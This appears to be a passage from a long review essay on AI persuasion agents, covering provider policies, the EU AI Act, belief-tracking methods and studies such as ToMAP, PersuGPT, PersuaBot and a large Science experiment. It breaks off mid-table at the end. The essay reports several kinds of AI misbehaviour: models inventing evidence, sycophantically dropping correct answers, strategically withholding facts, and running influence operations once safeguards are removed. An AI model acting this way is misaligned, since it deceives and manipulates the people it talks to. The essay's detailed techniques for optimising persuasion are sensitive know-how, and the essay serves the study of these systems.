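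Legitimate operators can run into refusals too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that the company's real-time safeguards may block some outputs, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the customer has broken a rule. If this happened during an argument about rents, the recipient would only see the agent stop responding.

Partial compliance is harder to spot. A campaign group's agent might begin its case for taller buildings by agreeing that they block sunlight and strain the sewers, when the group wanted a more forceful argument. The concession might well work better, since it can make a speaker seem fairer. But the group has still lost control of its message, and it won't know unless somebody reads the conversations.

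The agent may also win people over with arguments that the group would never have approved. It could tell a homeowner that denser building would raise the value of their land, and tell a tenant next door that it would make the area cheaper. Both claims may be partly true, but if the neighbours talk to each other, the group will look dishonest. The group could prevent this by approving a list of arguments in advance, but the agent would then be close to Shaikh's design and lose the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

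Invented evidence is the most serious of these failures because it can make an operator who wanted to persuade people honestly deceive them instead. A language model produces text that resembles its training data, so a made-up housing statistic can look exactly like a real one. Telling the model to persuade with plenty of information gives it more chances to make something up.

The speed of these systems makes their replies hard to check. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A supervisor would need roughly a minute to read one of these AI replies and far longer to look up its claims. The operator can have a second model check the replies, as Velez and colleagues did for timing, but then that model's mistakes need checking too. The operator can also review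 a sample of conversations afterwards, which may improve later ones but doesn't help people the agent has already misled.

### What providers and the law allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for manipulation, deception, political campaigning or lobbying. The company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. They prohibit public-facing campaign chatbots, and they prohibit individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they go out. A campaign may still have the model help draft a speech or a script that a person will deliver.

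If the city held a referendum on taller buildings, these rules would clearly forbid the group's agent. If the agent urged residents to write to their councillors, the ban on lobbying would probably cover it. The rules are less clear if the group only wants residents to think better of tall buildings, or if a health service uses an agent to argue that a vaccine is safe. Neither is campaigning by OpenAI's definition, so the main constraint would be the general ban on manipulation and deception.

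Anthropic banned all lobbying and campaign content until September 2025, when its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve voter and campaign targeting. Users had told the company that the blanket rule also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. By April 2026, Anthropic counted "creating campaign content" in its tests as a legitimate request that its models should fulfil. A campaign chatbot that was open about its purpose and didn't tailor its messages to voter profiles would seem to fit the approach Anthropic described then, but OpenAI would not allow it.

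Besides usage rules for customers, providers have risk frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Providers disagree about whether to include persuasion. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. They don't cover persuasion, but the company assesses harmful manipulation under a separate compliance framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it largely to usage rules and monitoring. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

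The case for including it has grown stronger as models need less supervision. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

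Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies to companies that put such a system on the market and to those that use it, so both could be liable.

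An agent that argues honestly for taller buildings is well outside this ban. One that invents rent statistics is using deception, but a regulator would still have to show that it distorted a decision, rather than just an opinion, and that significant harm was likely. The case would be easier against an agent that used false reports of deaths to frighten people out of a vaccine. The Act refers to effects as well as objectives, so an operator could not escape the ban just by denying that it meant to distort behaviour. Laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine can apply even when its arguments are honest and harmless.

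### Who decides which positions get an advocate

These rules give providers a power that suppliers of telephones or leaflets never had. A customer turned down by one printer can usually find another who will do the job equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI systems out-persuaded even elite debaters, warn that contests over public opinion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. With that access, a campaign might beat one with better arguments and more talented advocates. If so, a company helps decide who wins when it chooses which positions its best model will argue for.

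An AI provider can influence campaigns without openly favouring a side. A ban on campaign chatbots hurts a party with few volunteers more than one that can send canvassers to every street, even if the ban sounds neutral. Exceptions are another problem, because OpenAI may grant them to specific partners case by case. Providers also have a stake in some debates. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic partly because AI developers have shown an interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied the policy.

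The reply is that cheap advocacy helps small groups most. A property developer can already afford lobbyists, researchers and a call centre. A tenants' association may have three volunteers with free evenings, and an agent would let them answer detailed questions about planning law at midnight, at a cost per conversation they could probably afford. On this view, the greater danger is a provider that restricts political persuasion too tightly, since that would favour organisations that can pay people to do it.

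I find this reply convincing about the cost of making arguments, but less so about the cost of getting anyone to listen. The developer can deploy an agent too, and can pay for advertisements that bring people to it. If residents will put up with only one or two such conversations, being able to make arguments cheaply won't help the tenants much. Small groups would gain most where they already have residents' attention, for instance among their own members or neighbours, or where the other side hasn't campaigned.

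Operators can also avoid a provider's rules by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V3.2, the other model in the basic-income experiment, is open-weight. Such models limit the power of any one company, as long as they are nearly as persuasive as the best closed ones. But they weaken safeguards to the same extent, because anyone can use them, whether a tenants' association that OpenAI has turned away or someone planning a campaign about invented vaccine deaths.

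## Reading the recipient and answering objections

A recipient who opposes a lower drinking age because of road deaths may already agree that 18-year-olds deserve the rights of other adults, in which case an agent gains nothing by arguing for those rights. To choose a better argument, the agent needs an estimate of what the recipient believes and some account of how those beliefs combine into an attitude.

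### Adding up beliefs

Shaikh used Fishbein and Ajzen's summative model for this. It treats an attitude as a sum over a person's salient beliefs, meaning the ones that come readily to mind:

A = Σ bᵢeᵢ

Here bᵢ is how strongly the person holds belief i, and eᵢ is how good or bad they consider the thing it describes. Suppose strength runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) and evaluation from −3 to +3. An imaginary recipient might hold four salient beliefs about lowering the age from 21 to 18:

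| Belief about a lower age | Strength (b) | Evaluation (e) | b × e | Most an agent could add by changing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More young people would die in crashes | 0.8 | −3 | −2.4 | 2.4 |
| School pupils would get alcohol from 18-year-old friends | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| People of 18 would have the same rights as other adults | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 | 0.2 |
| Young people would drink in bars and not at hidden parties | 0.2 | +2 | +0.4 | 1.6 |

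The total is −1.4, so the recipient is against the change. The agent can gain most by weakening the belief about crashes. Lowering its strength by 0.1 raises the total by 0.3, while an equally large change in the strength of any other belief moves the total by 0.2. The recipient becomes a supporter once that strength falls below one third. The argument from rights would achieve almost nothing, because the recipient already accepts it. The agent could still argue that equal rights matter more than the recipient thinks, since raising that evaluation from +2 to +3 would add 0.9 to the total.

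The formula gives the value of a change in belief but not how hard the change is to produce. If the recipient has read a lot about road deaths, a good argument might weaken their belief about them by only 0.1, for a gain of 0.3. If they have never thought about where young people drink, the same effort might strengthen their belief about that from 0.2 to 0.6, for a gain of 0.8. There is also an ethical problem, because if a lower drinking age really would kill more people, the biggest gain available comes from talking someone out of a true belief.

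### How Shaikh's agent estimated beliefs

People can report these numbers in a survey, but during a chat the agent has to infer them. Shaikh's program labelled each message with its topic, polarity (positive or negative) and dialogue act, such as an assertion, agreement or disagreement. It used the labels to update its estimates of each participant's beliefs in real time.

For example, a participant might write that teenagers drive badly enough when sober. This is a negative assertion about road accidents, so the agent can raise its estimate that the writer expects more crashes and considers them bad. If someone else replies "exactly", the agent can attribute the same belief to that person, because the reply signals agreement even though it doesn't mention a topic.

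These labels show whether an evaluation is positive or negative much better than they show how strong it is. Someone who rates crashes at −1 may write nearly the same sentence as someone who rates them at −3, although changing the second person's belief would have three times the effect. Silence is also ambiguous, since a participant who never mentions rights may take them for granted or may not care about them. Shaikh could have checked the agent's estimates against the survey answers, but the 2017 summary reports only the change in attitudes, not how accurately the agent read people.

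### Argument graphs and their edges

Computer scientists use an argument graph to record which argument answers which, something a list of beliefs doesn't show. Each node is an argument, and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. Castagna and colleagues set out the standard rule for deciding which arguments survive. A set of arguments is defensible if none of its members attack one another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return.

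Suppose one argument for letting 18-year-olds drink is that they are adults, and another argument attacks it by saying they would crash more cars. The first argument can't be defended on its own, but it can be defended alongside a third, that late buses would keep drinkers off the road, because the third answers the attack. When two arguments attack each other and no other argument affects either, the rule allows a person to hold either one. The graph therefore shows which positions someone could reasonably defend, but an agent also needs information about which arguments the recipient believes.

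Andrews, Manandhar and De Boni (2008), in *Argumentative Human Computer Dialogue for Automated Persuasion*, combined a running record of the user's beliefs with a graph whose arrows stood for support, not attack. Users imagined surviving a plane crash in the desert and ranked items such as a knife, a compass and a map by usefulness. The system then argued for a different ranking. For example, to move the flashlight above the air map, it planned a route through the graph that started from facts nearly anyone would accept: rescuers probably know where the plane is, so the survivors should stay put, so a map is less useful.

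A classifier then labelled each reply as agreement or disagreement. On transcripts of meetings, it was right 83% of the time. When the user agreed, the system added the belief to its record. When the user disagreed, it tried a "local repair", a further argument for the same step. One user objected that nobody would be moving around at night, and the system answered that night was the best time to collect water. If the repairs failed, it looked for another line of argument that started from what the user had already accepted. If there was none, it dropped that goal.

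Nobody can put every possible objection into such a graph. Andrews and colleagues wrote 187 reply patterns for the desert scenario, work they called slow and tedious, and borrowed 3,737 general ones from a chatbot called Alice. A user who said they were diabetic and needed to keep the food would have had a good reason for their ranking, but unless someone had foreseen that reason, the system could only have repeated a stock defence or made a friendly remark. The general patterns would have kept the conversation going and so hidden the fact that the system had no answer.

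Andrews and colleagues reported that mixing planned argument with chat made users more comfortable and the dialogue more persuasive. They measured persuasion by counting, before and after the conversation, the pairs of items that the user and the system ranked in opposite orders. However, the system always defended the exact reverse of the user's first ranking, so disagreement started at its maximum. Any change in the user's ranking therefore counted as movement towards the system, even if the user had just had second thoughts. Researchers can use the score to compare two versions of the system, but the score by itself can't show that either version persuaded anyone.

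Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London, works on automated persuasion systems for purposes such as getting drivers to stop texting or patients to drink less. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) recorded recipients' concerns as well as their beliefs. A student and a parent might both believe that a lower drinking age would extend adult rights and cause more crashes, but the student might care more about the rights and the parent more about the crashes. Concerns play roughly the same role as evaluations in Fishbein and Ajzen's model. In a study with human participants, a system that used both beliefs and concerns to choose its moves outperformed a baseline that ignored them. This is direct evidence that reading the recipient can help, at least when the agent must choose from a fixed stock of arguments.

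### ToMAP

A language model can compose an answer to the diabetic survivor, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of arguments. But it doesn't keep an explicit record of what the recipient accepts unless someone adds one. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) added one to a small model. The name stands for "Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader", and theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Han and colleagues wanted to correct model persuaders' tendency to state their case and then repeat it.

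In one program, the persuader first lists reasons someone might give for the opposite view. If it is arguing for a lower drinking age, these might include car crashes, drinking at school and harm to health. A separate classifier then reads the conversation and estimates, on a five-level scale, how much the recipient agrees with three of these reasons. The persuader receives the reasons and the estimates before it writes. If the recipient seems convinced by the point about crashes but less sure about schools, the persuader can concentrate on schools or prepare a more careful answer on crashes.

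Han and colleagues trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The recipient was another language model, which they told to start out opposed to the persuader's claim. It rated its agreement with both the claim and its opposite, since language models sometimes agree with both. The persuader scored higher the further those ratings moved in its favour.

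The table gives average results for a persuader built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, tested on the recipient it had trained with. Agreement is scored from 0 to 100.

| Version of the persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 |
| Untrained, but given predicted objections and attitudes | 8.2 |
| Trained without either | 14.7 |
| Trained with predicted objections only | 11.9 |
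| Trained with predicted objections and attitudes | 19.2 |
| Trained with predicted objections and the recipient's true attitudes | 19.4 |

The extra information didn't help the untrained model. Predicted objections alone gave a worse result than training without them, perhaps because the persuader used its turns to rebut objections the recipient didn't hold. The gain came from knowing which objections the recipient held, and a rough idea was enough. The classifier picked the exact level 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for guessing, yet the persuader did almost as well with the classifier's predictions as with the true answers.

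Across three recipients and three collections of topics, this persuader averaged 17.5 points, ahead of GPT-4o (12.5) and level with Gemma 3 (17.3), a model nine times its size. It kept gaining over ten turns, while the version trained without the added information levelled off after about three.

The results were weaker when the recipient changed. The classifier had learned from the answers of one Qwen model. Against a Llama recipient, the persuader that used the classifier did worse on all three collections than the one trained without it. Against Microsoft's Phi-4, it barely beat the untrained model (22.0 points to 21.5). A second persuader, built on Llama, transferred much better, beating its untrained version by about 11 points against both unfamiliar recipients. So only some of what a persuader learns carries over to other recipients.

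### Simulated recipients and real ones

ToMAP never argued with people. Han and colleagues asked human experts to read 100 of its conversations and judge the recipient's final attitude, and their judgements matched the recipient's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the recipient's words fitted its score, but not that the same arguments would have changed a person's attitude.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested that more directly, with posts from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that also supplied ToMAP's training topics. People there post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Eight language models played the posters and judged whether each reply would have changed their view. Half the replies had changed the real poster's view, so random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the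 time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18.

A human stranger playing the poster might not do much better, because people differ widely in what convinces them. The pattern of the models' errors is more worrying. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade the real posters but less likely to persuade the models, which favoured replies close to the original post. Confident wording helped persuade people but had no reliable effect on the models. A persuader trained with these models as recipients could learn to stay close to what the recipient has already said when a new point would have worked better.

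Simulated recipients also change their opinions too readily. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three subjects, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. Six models then each simulated every participant. When the models were given a participant's starting opinion, five of the six got the average final opinion about right. But people often didn't change their minds at all, and when they did, they tended to change them a lot. The models made small changes much more often than people did. A persuader trained on these simulations would therefore often get small rewards for messages that wouldn't have changed most people's minds.

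The worst case is a recipient that changes its mind without being given an argument. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared five current language models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or false. When an ordinary language model played the recipient, the naive persuader ranked second of the six. It ranked first when the recipient also had a written description of how its beliefs were connected.

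It came last against a different kind of recipient, in which a language model split each message into claims and scored how much each one supported the persuader's side. A program then adjusted the recipient's beliefs, stored as linked probabilities, and the language model put the result into words. The linked probabilities are similar to Fishbein and Ajzen's sum but more elaborate. The design resists empty repetition, but how well it predicts real people is less certain. A language-model judge rated its conversations as human-like as real ones, but in a small test, this recipient was barely more accurate than the ordinary ones at predicting how people's beliefs changed.

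### Persuading without reading

An agent may not need an accurate picture of a person to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked persuaders to influence a bot that was choosing one of three policies. Rhetoric could not work, because the bot considered only its assigned values and the facts it had. It started with only some of the facts, and with all of them it would choose a different policy from the one the persuader was promoting. The persuader therefore had to reveal the facts that favoured that policy and withhold others. The bot answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing.

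When persuaders could see what the bot they were trying to persuade knew and valued, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to find this out by asking, o3's success rate fell to 6%, no better than chance, while people succeeded 29% of the time. o3 asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed twice as many facts.

People with their own values then replaced the bot. Without any information about them, o3 persuaded 43% of them, about the same as the human persuaders' 37%, although it asked an average of only 0.6 questions per conversation. People volunteer what they care about and, unlike the bot, don't penalise a persuader for irrelevant facts. When o3 could see their survey answers, it succeeded in 17 of 18 conversations, which suggests that it could use information about the recipient but did little to obtain it. The model dates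 from April 2025, and its successors may ask better questions.

This is more compatible with Hadoux and colleagues' result than it seems, because a system with few arguments and few moves has to choose well, while a language model can offer so many considerations that some are likely to suit the recipient by chance. That would also fit the small gain from personalisation that a large experiment published in *Science* found in 2025.

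### Counter-persuasion

Recipients also argue back, and in a group chat they may win over someone the agent was trying to persuade. Shaikh wanted her agent to detect this and respond.

Detecting persuasion is harder than detecting disagreement. "Wouldn't that mean more crashes?" could be a sincere question or the start of an attempt to persuade, and one message is rarely enough to tell. A series of messages that all push towards one conclusion is better evidence, as with the minimum-wage agent. The labels in Shaikh's program could in principle reveal such a pattern, for instance when one participant repeatedly makes negative assertions about the proposal and disagrees with everyone who defends it.

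Nobody could have persuaded Shaikh's agent, because none of its rules allowed its viewpoint to change. But the two majority members could win over the one person on the agent's side, so the agent had to answer their arguments before they persuaded that person. Shaikh tested the persuasion and counter-persuasion strategies together and reported one result for overall attitude. That result can't show whether the agent ever detected an attempt at persuasion, or whether its answers made a difference.

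To answer objections, she followed advice from research on minority influence to be consistent yet flexible, because a minority that wavers gives others little reason to reconsider and one that never bends looks dogmatic. On the drinking age, an agent could keep arguing for 18 while conceding that crashes are a real problem and backing stricter limits for new drivers. It is less clear whether the agent may settle for 19, which would be flexible but would give up part of the viewpoint. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which part is fixed.

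ToMAP's persuader developed a similar approach through training. It was instructed never to switch sides, and it came to use concessions and common ground more often than the untrained model did. However, the research on minorities concerns people who hold out against a group. A private chat has no group, and a recipient who knows that a program was built to hold its position has little reason to admire its consistency.

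### How easily language models give way

Unlike Shaikh's agent, one built on a language model can lose the argument. It may abandon a position simply because the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) recounts that post-training is part of the cause, because human raters tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs.

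*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models responded to the quality of an objection, but even more to its tone. They were more likely to accept a better rebuttal and less likely to abandon a correct answer. But a casual, confident rebuttal changed their answers up to 84.5% of the time and led them to drop correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

A model's stated confidence does not reliably predict whether it will keep its answer under persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) compared six models' confidence in their answers before several rounds of persuasion. GPT-4o-mini was more confident in the answers it later kept (4.56) than in those it dropped at the first challenge (4.20). The smaller of two Qwen models was less confident in the answers it kept (2.85) than in those it dropped at the first challenge (4.01).

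Some models may have no settled position to change on controversial questions with no agreed answer. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for their view, showed them the opposite one, and asked again immediately and after eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1-nano ended up with a changed view in 69% of trials when the message appealed to authority and in 52% when it used no persuasive tactic. Llama 3.1 8B changed its view in 87% of trials without any tactic and less often with every tactic tested. When answers change this often without much argument, a high rate of "persuasion" may mostly reflect how unstable they already were.

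Persuasion can also affect how an agent does unrelated work. After a persuasive exchange on another subject, agents doing web research took 56% longer than a baseline and visited 16% more sites. Jeong and colleagues found that the most easily persuaded agents were not reliably the ones whose later behaviour changed most, so an operator can't predict these changes just by testing how firmly an agent holds its views.

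Training a model to stand firm is easy to overdo. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared training on examples of resisting wrong challenges, examples of accepting correct ones, and a mixture of both. Models trained only to resist got better at keeping right answers but lost the ability to accept corrections. The mixture gave the best overall accuracy. It also helped pairs of models working together and made their results depend less on which model answered first.

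That method needs questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody can say which challenges a model should accept. A crash figure can be checked for accuracy, but whether 18 is the right drinking age depends partly on how much someone values freedom and safety. An operator could make an agent consistent yet flexible by training it to accept factual corrections while holding its viewpoint. Holding the viewpoint might not take much training, because most of these tests challenged the models' own answers, and a model instructed to argue one side probably gives way less often.

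### Can an immovable agent take part in a discussion?

If the operator succeeds, the agent will answer every objection and never change its conclusion. Krabbe's account of the duty to retract suggests that such an agent isn't a full party to a critical discussion. But retraction is a demanding standard. Many people enter political arguments with no intention of changing their minds, and we still call those arguments discussions.

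Even a stubborn person can be wrong about how stubborn they are. Someone who was sure they would never support a lower drinking age may still be thinking about an argument for it a week later. An agent whose viewpoint is fixed by its instructions can't be persuaded this way, however good the recipient's argument is. ToMAP's training used objections only as information about the recipient's attitude and how to shift it, and the persuader received no reward for recognising that an objection was correct. Andrews and colleagues' system was more restrained and dropped goals it couldn't defend, but it only stopped trying to convince the user and still kept the belief.

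Talking with an agent that has been assigned a side can still be worthwhile. The recipient may learn facts, find weak points in their own view, or discover that the best case for the other side is poor. Law students and debaters practise against opponents who argue an assigned side, and they benefit because they know the side is assigned. A recipient who doesn't know this about the agent may spend an hour raising objections, believing that a good enough one could change its position.

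The operator can change its position, though the agent can't. A campaign that reads its transcripts might find that hundreds of recipients raised an objection about rural roads that the agent never answers well. If the campaign changes its proposal in response, those recipients have taken part in a discussion with it through the agent, but if it uses the transcripts only to write a better rebuttal, they have helped it argue against them.

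## Choosing what to say on any topic

An agent that has worked out what a recipient believes still has to decide what to write next. The decision is easy to state. Let h be the conversation so far, m a message the agent could send, and S the distance the recipient's opinion will have moved towards the viewpoint by the end. The agent should send

m* = arg maxₘ E[S | h, m]

which means the message with the greatest expected shift. The expectation, E, averages over everything the recipient might say next, with likelier replies counting for more. It assumes that the agent goes on choosing well in later turns.

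Suppose an agent argues for a charge on cars entering a city centre. It could cite a figure about air pollution, which would move the recipient two points immediately and one more later. Or it could ask what they dislike about the charge, which by itself moves nobody. Half of recipients would answer that it costs too much, and the agent's reply would move them six points. The other half would answer that it is unfair to people who drive to work, and the agent's reply would move them four. Asking the question would therefore gain five points on average (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4), compared with three for citing the figure, but an agent that looked only one message ahead would cite the figure.

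Nobody can calculate these values exactly, because nobody knows how a given person will react to a given sentence. A working agent instead relies on a supply of messages, a way of predicting reactions, and a measure of success. How easily it adapts to a new topic depends on how much of this its developers have to rebuild.

### From rules to planning

Shaikh replaced the calculation with rules that used the labels on each incoming message to select a dialogue act and an argument from her stock. For example, a rule might make the agent disagree whenever someone criticises a lower drinking age, and add an argument for it on the same point.

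Such rules carry over well from one topic to another, since people agree and disagree about paper towels in much the same way as about alcohol. However, Shaikh had to collect new arguments for each topic. Fixed rules also contain no estimate of S. If contradicting a worried parent straight away tends to backfire, the program will keep doing it until somebody rewrites the rule.

The computer scientists Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus used planning instead. Their agent, SPA, which they introduced in *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion* (2016), joined a formal model of arguments to machine learning and Markov optimisation. In a Markov model, the program summarises the conversation as a state, such as "has heard the pollution figure and objects to the cost". Each move leads to various new states with certain probabilities, which depend only on the current state and not on how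 the conversation got there. The value of a state is then

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where a is a move, s′ is a state it might lead to, and the value of a final state is how far the recipient has shifted. The planner can work backwards from the end, so it will ask a question now if the answer is likely to help later.

The simplification makes planning possible. If an agent can choose from ten arguments and a recipient from ten replies at each of five turns, there are ten billion possible conversations. Many of them end up in the same state, which the planner has to evaluate only once.

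In preliminary experiments, SPA produced more attitude change than two simpler agents. In two fuller experiments, with more than 100 people altogether, it persuaded people significantly more often than a baseline agent and did no worse than people persuading one another. The comparison with the baseline is the stronger result, because finding no shortfall against people means little in a sample this small. Even with 50 people on each side and a success rate of about half, an experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was around 27 percentage points or more.

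Planning improves an agent's choice of message but doesn't add to the messages it can choose from. To use SPA on a new topic, someone would have to map the arguments about it and gather data on how people respond to them, which is more preparation than Shaikh's rules required.

### PersuGPT and its invented conversations

A language model can write arguments on almost any topic, but it may choose them badly. *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to train one to choose better. Before each reply, the system, PersuGPT, writes a hidden note about what the recipient seems to intend and which strategy would suit. In one example, a man's friend is urging him to buy a home alarm, and he asks whether alarms are expensive and complicated. PersuGPT notes that he is becoming interested and that the reply should address cost and complexity by explaining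 the alarm's smart features.

Jin and colleagues had no large collection of real persuasive conversations on varied subjects, so they used GPT-4 to generate artificial ones. It first wrote 13,000 situations across about 35 domains, giving each situation a background, a goal and a list of strategies, and then wrote about 76,000 conversations. When they told GPT-4 to play a part, such as a rebellious daughter arguing with her father, it wrote stilted replies or pointed out that it was an AI. They got more natural dialogue by asking it to write the whole conversation as a story.

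The collection contains 229,598 different strategies, but only about 7,300 of them appear ten or more times. One rare strategy is to stress the demand for the programming language Python. Shaikh's program had the same few moves for every topic, whereas PersuGPT makes up a set of strategies for each situation.

Jin and colleagues then trained the model on simulated outcomes. PersuGPT drafted two replies at the same point in a conversation. Another language model, which had learned to play the recipient from GPT-4's conversations, continued the exchange from each draft, and GPT-4 judged which continuation was better as they grew longer. A reply's score was

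R = Σ wⱼIⱼ

where Iⱼ is 1 if its continuation was ahead after j further turns and 0 if it was behind. The weights wⱼ shrink as j grows. With made-up weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a reply that is ahead at the first and third comparisons scores 0.7 and its rival scores 0.3. Further training made PersuGPT likelier to write the higher-scoring reply.

This roughly estimates the expected shift by simulating the rest of the conversation, but R differs from S. GPT-4 judged the continuations on relevance and emotional factors as well as persuasiveness, so it could prefer a pleasant conversation that convinced nobody. R also gives more weight to the early turns, which Jin and colleagues thought more critical, while S depends only on the recipient's final position. An agent trained on R might therefore learn to cite the pollution figure when asking the question would have produced a larger shift.

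In tests, ChatGPT rated PersuGPT's replies better than GPT-4's in 60.4% of comparisons, even though GPT-4 also wrote notes on intent and strategy. Human raters gave PersuGPT an average score of 4.35 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for GPT-4. Nobody measured whether anyone's opinion changed. Because GPT-4 wrote the training conversations and judged the simulations, PersuGPT may partly have learned to write what OpenAI's models rate as persuasive. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 85% of 100 simulated pairs, but they too were judging conversations rather than being persuaded themselves.

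An operator can give PersuGPT a new topic just by describing the situation and the goal. Jin and colleagues also trained ten versions, each on 200 situations from a single domain, and tested them on history, marketing and politics. The version trained on science did consistently well on all three, and the versions in general did far better on new domains than a model trained on real conversations about giving to charity. When they tuned the full PersuGPT on those charity conversations, the rate at which ChatGPT chose its replies fell from 82.2% to 55.0% as the amount of data grew. Specialising may have made PersuGPT less persuasive, or ChatGPT's choices may have favoured the earlier style.

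### PersuaBot and its document collection

Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) used no special training in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*. They assumed that a general model already chooses good strategies and that the problem is the facts it makes up. One model, asked to raise money for Save the Children, invented a story about Maria, a girl the charity had rescued from poverty. A fact-checker that simply deleted Maria would leave the appeal without a story.

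Their system, PersuaBot, has a language model draft a reply and divide it into parts by purpose, such as stating the charity's reach or telling a story about its impact. It checks the claims in each part against a collection of documents. When the documents don't support a claim, PersuaBot searches for something that would serve the same purpose. A search for inspiring stories of children the charity had helped turned up Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen, and PersuaBot used their story in place of Maria's. If a search finds nothing, PersuaBot drops that part.

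Furumai and colleagues applied the system to charity donations, travel to Japan and protection against respiratory illness. For each topic, they changed only the task description and the documents, which came from official websites. With the system running on GPT-3.5, they counted 72 different strategies in simulated conversations about donations, 82 in those about travel and 51 in those about health.

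For the donation task they also recruited 160 people to play potential donors, 40 for each of four systems:

| System | Persuasiveness (1 to 5) | Claims the documents supported |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 3.9 | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.5 | 76.1% |
| Chatbot designed by hand for this charity | 3.3 | 79.9% |
| Chatbot designed for factual accuracy | 3.1 | 88.8% |

The factual improvement over plain GPT-3.5 is large, but the gain in persuasiveness is less certain. If the spreads that Furumai and colleagues report are standard deviations, the gap of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.22, and chance would produce a gap that big about 7% of the time. The safer reading is that PersuaBot replaced invented evidence without making the model less persuasive, which was the harder part of the task. These scores are again ratings, and the participants were only pretending to decide whether to donate.

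PersuaBot also repeated itself when some real people kept replying that they would not donate. This weakness had not appeared in the simulations. The simulated users had volunteered more of their thoughts and feelings, which gave PersuaBot something to respond to.

For a new topic, PersuaBot needs documents but not arguments or sample conversations. On a disputed question, whoever chooses the documents decides which claims will pass. An operator who wants the city to charge motorists could load reports from the city's transport department, and an opponent could load reports from a motoring association. Each agent would support its claims with its own documents, and both might score above 90%.

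### 19 models and 707 political positions

Good ratings do not show that an agent can change opinions, let alone on any topic. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured opinion change across a far wider range of topics. Its three experiments, run in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, had 19 language models argue for a total of 707 positions.

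The researchers report 76,977 participants, which the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) rounds to nearly 77,000. This figure counts people once for each experiment they joined, and 42,357 different people took part.

Each participant rated their agreement with three statements on an issue from 0 to 100, explained their view, and then talked with a model for two to ten turns before rating the statements again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Ten of the 707 positions came from opinion polls. The researchers assembled the other 697 from poll topics and GPT-4o's suggestions, then checked them by hand. They did not collect arguments for any of the positions.

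The average persuasive effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

To find out what makes an agent persuasive, they varied one thing at a time:

| What changed | Gain (points) | Persuasive effect without it |
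|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the recipient | 0.43 | 8.5 |

#### Model scale

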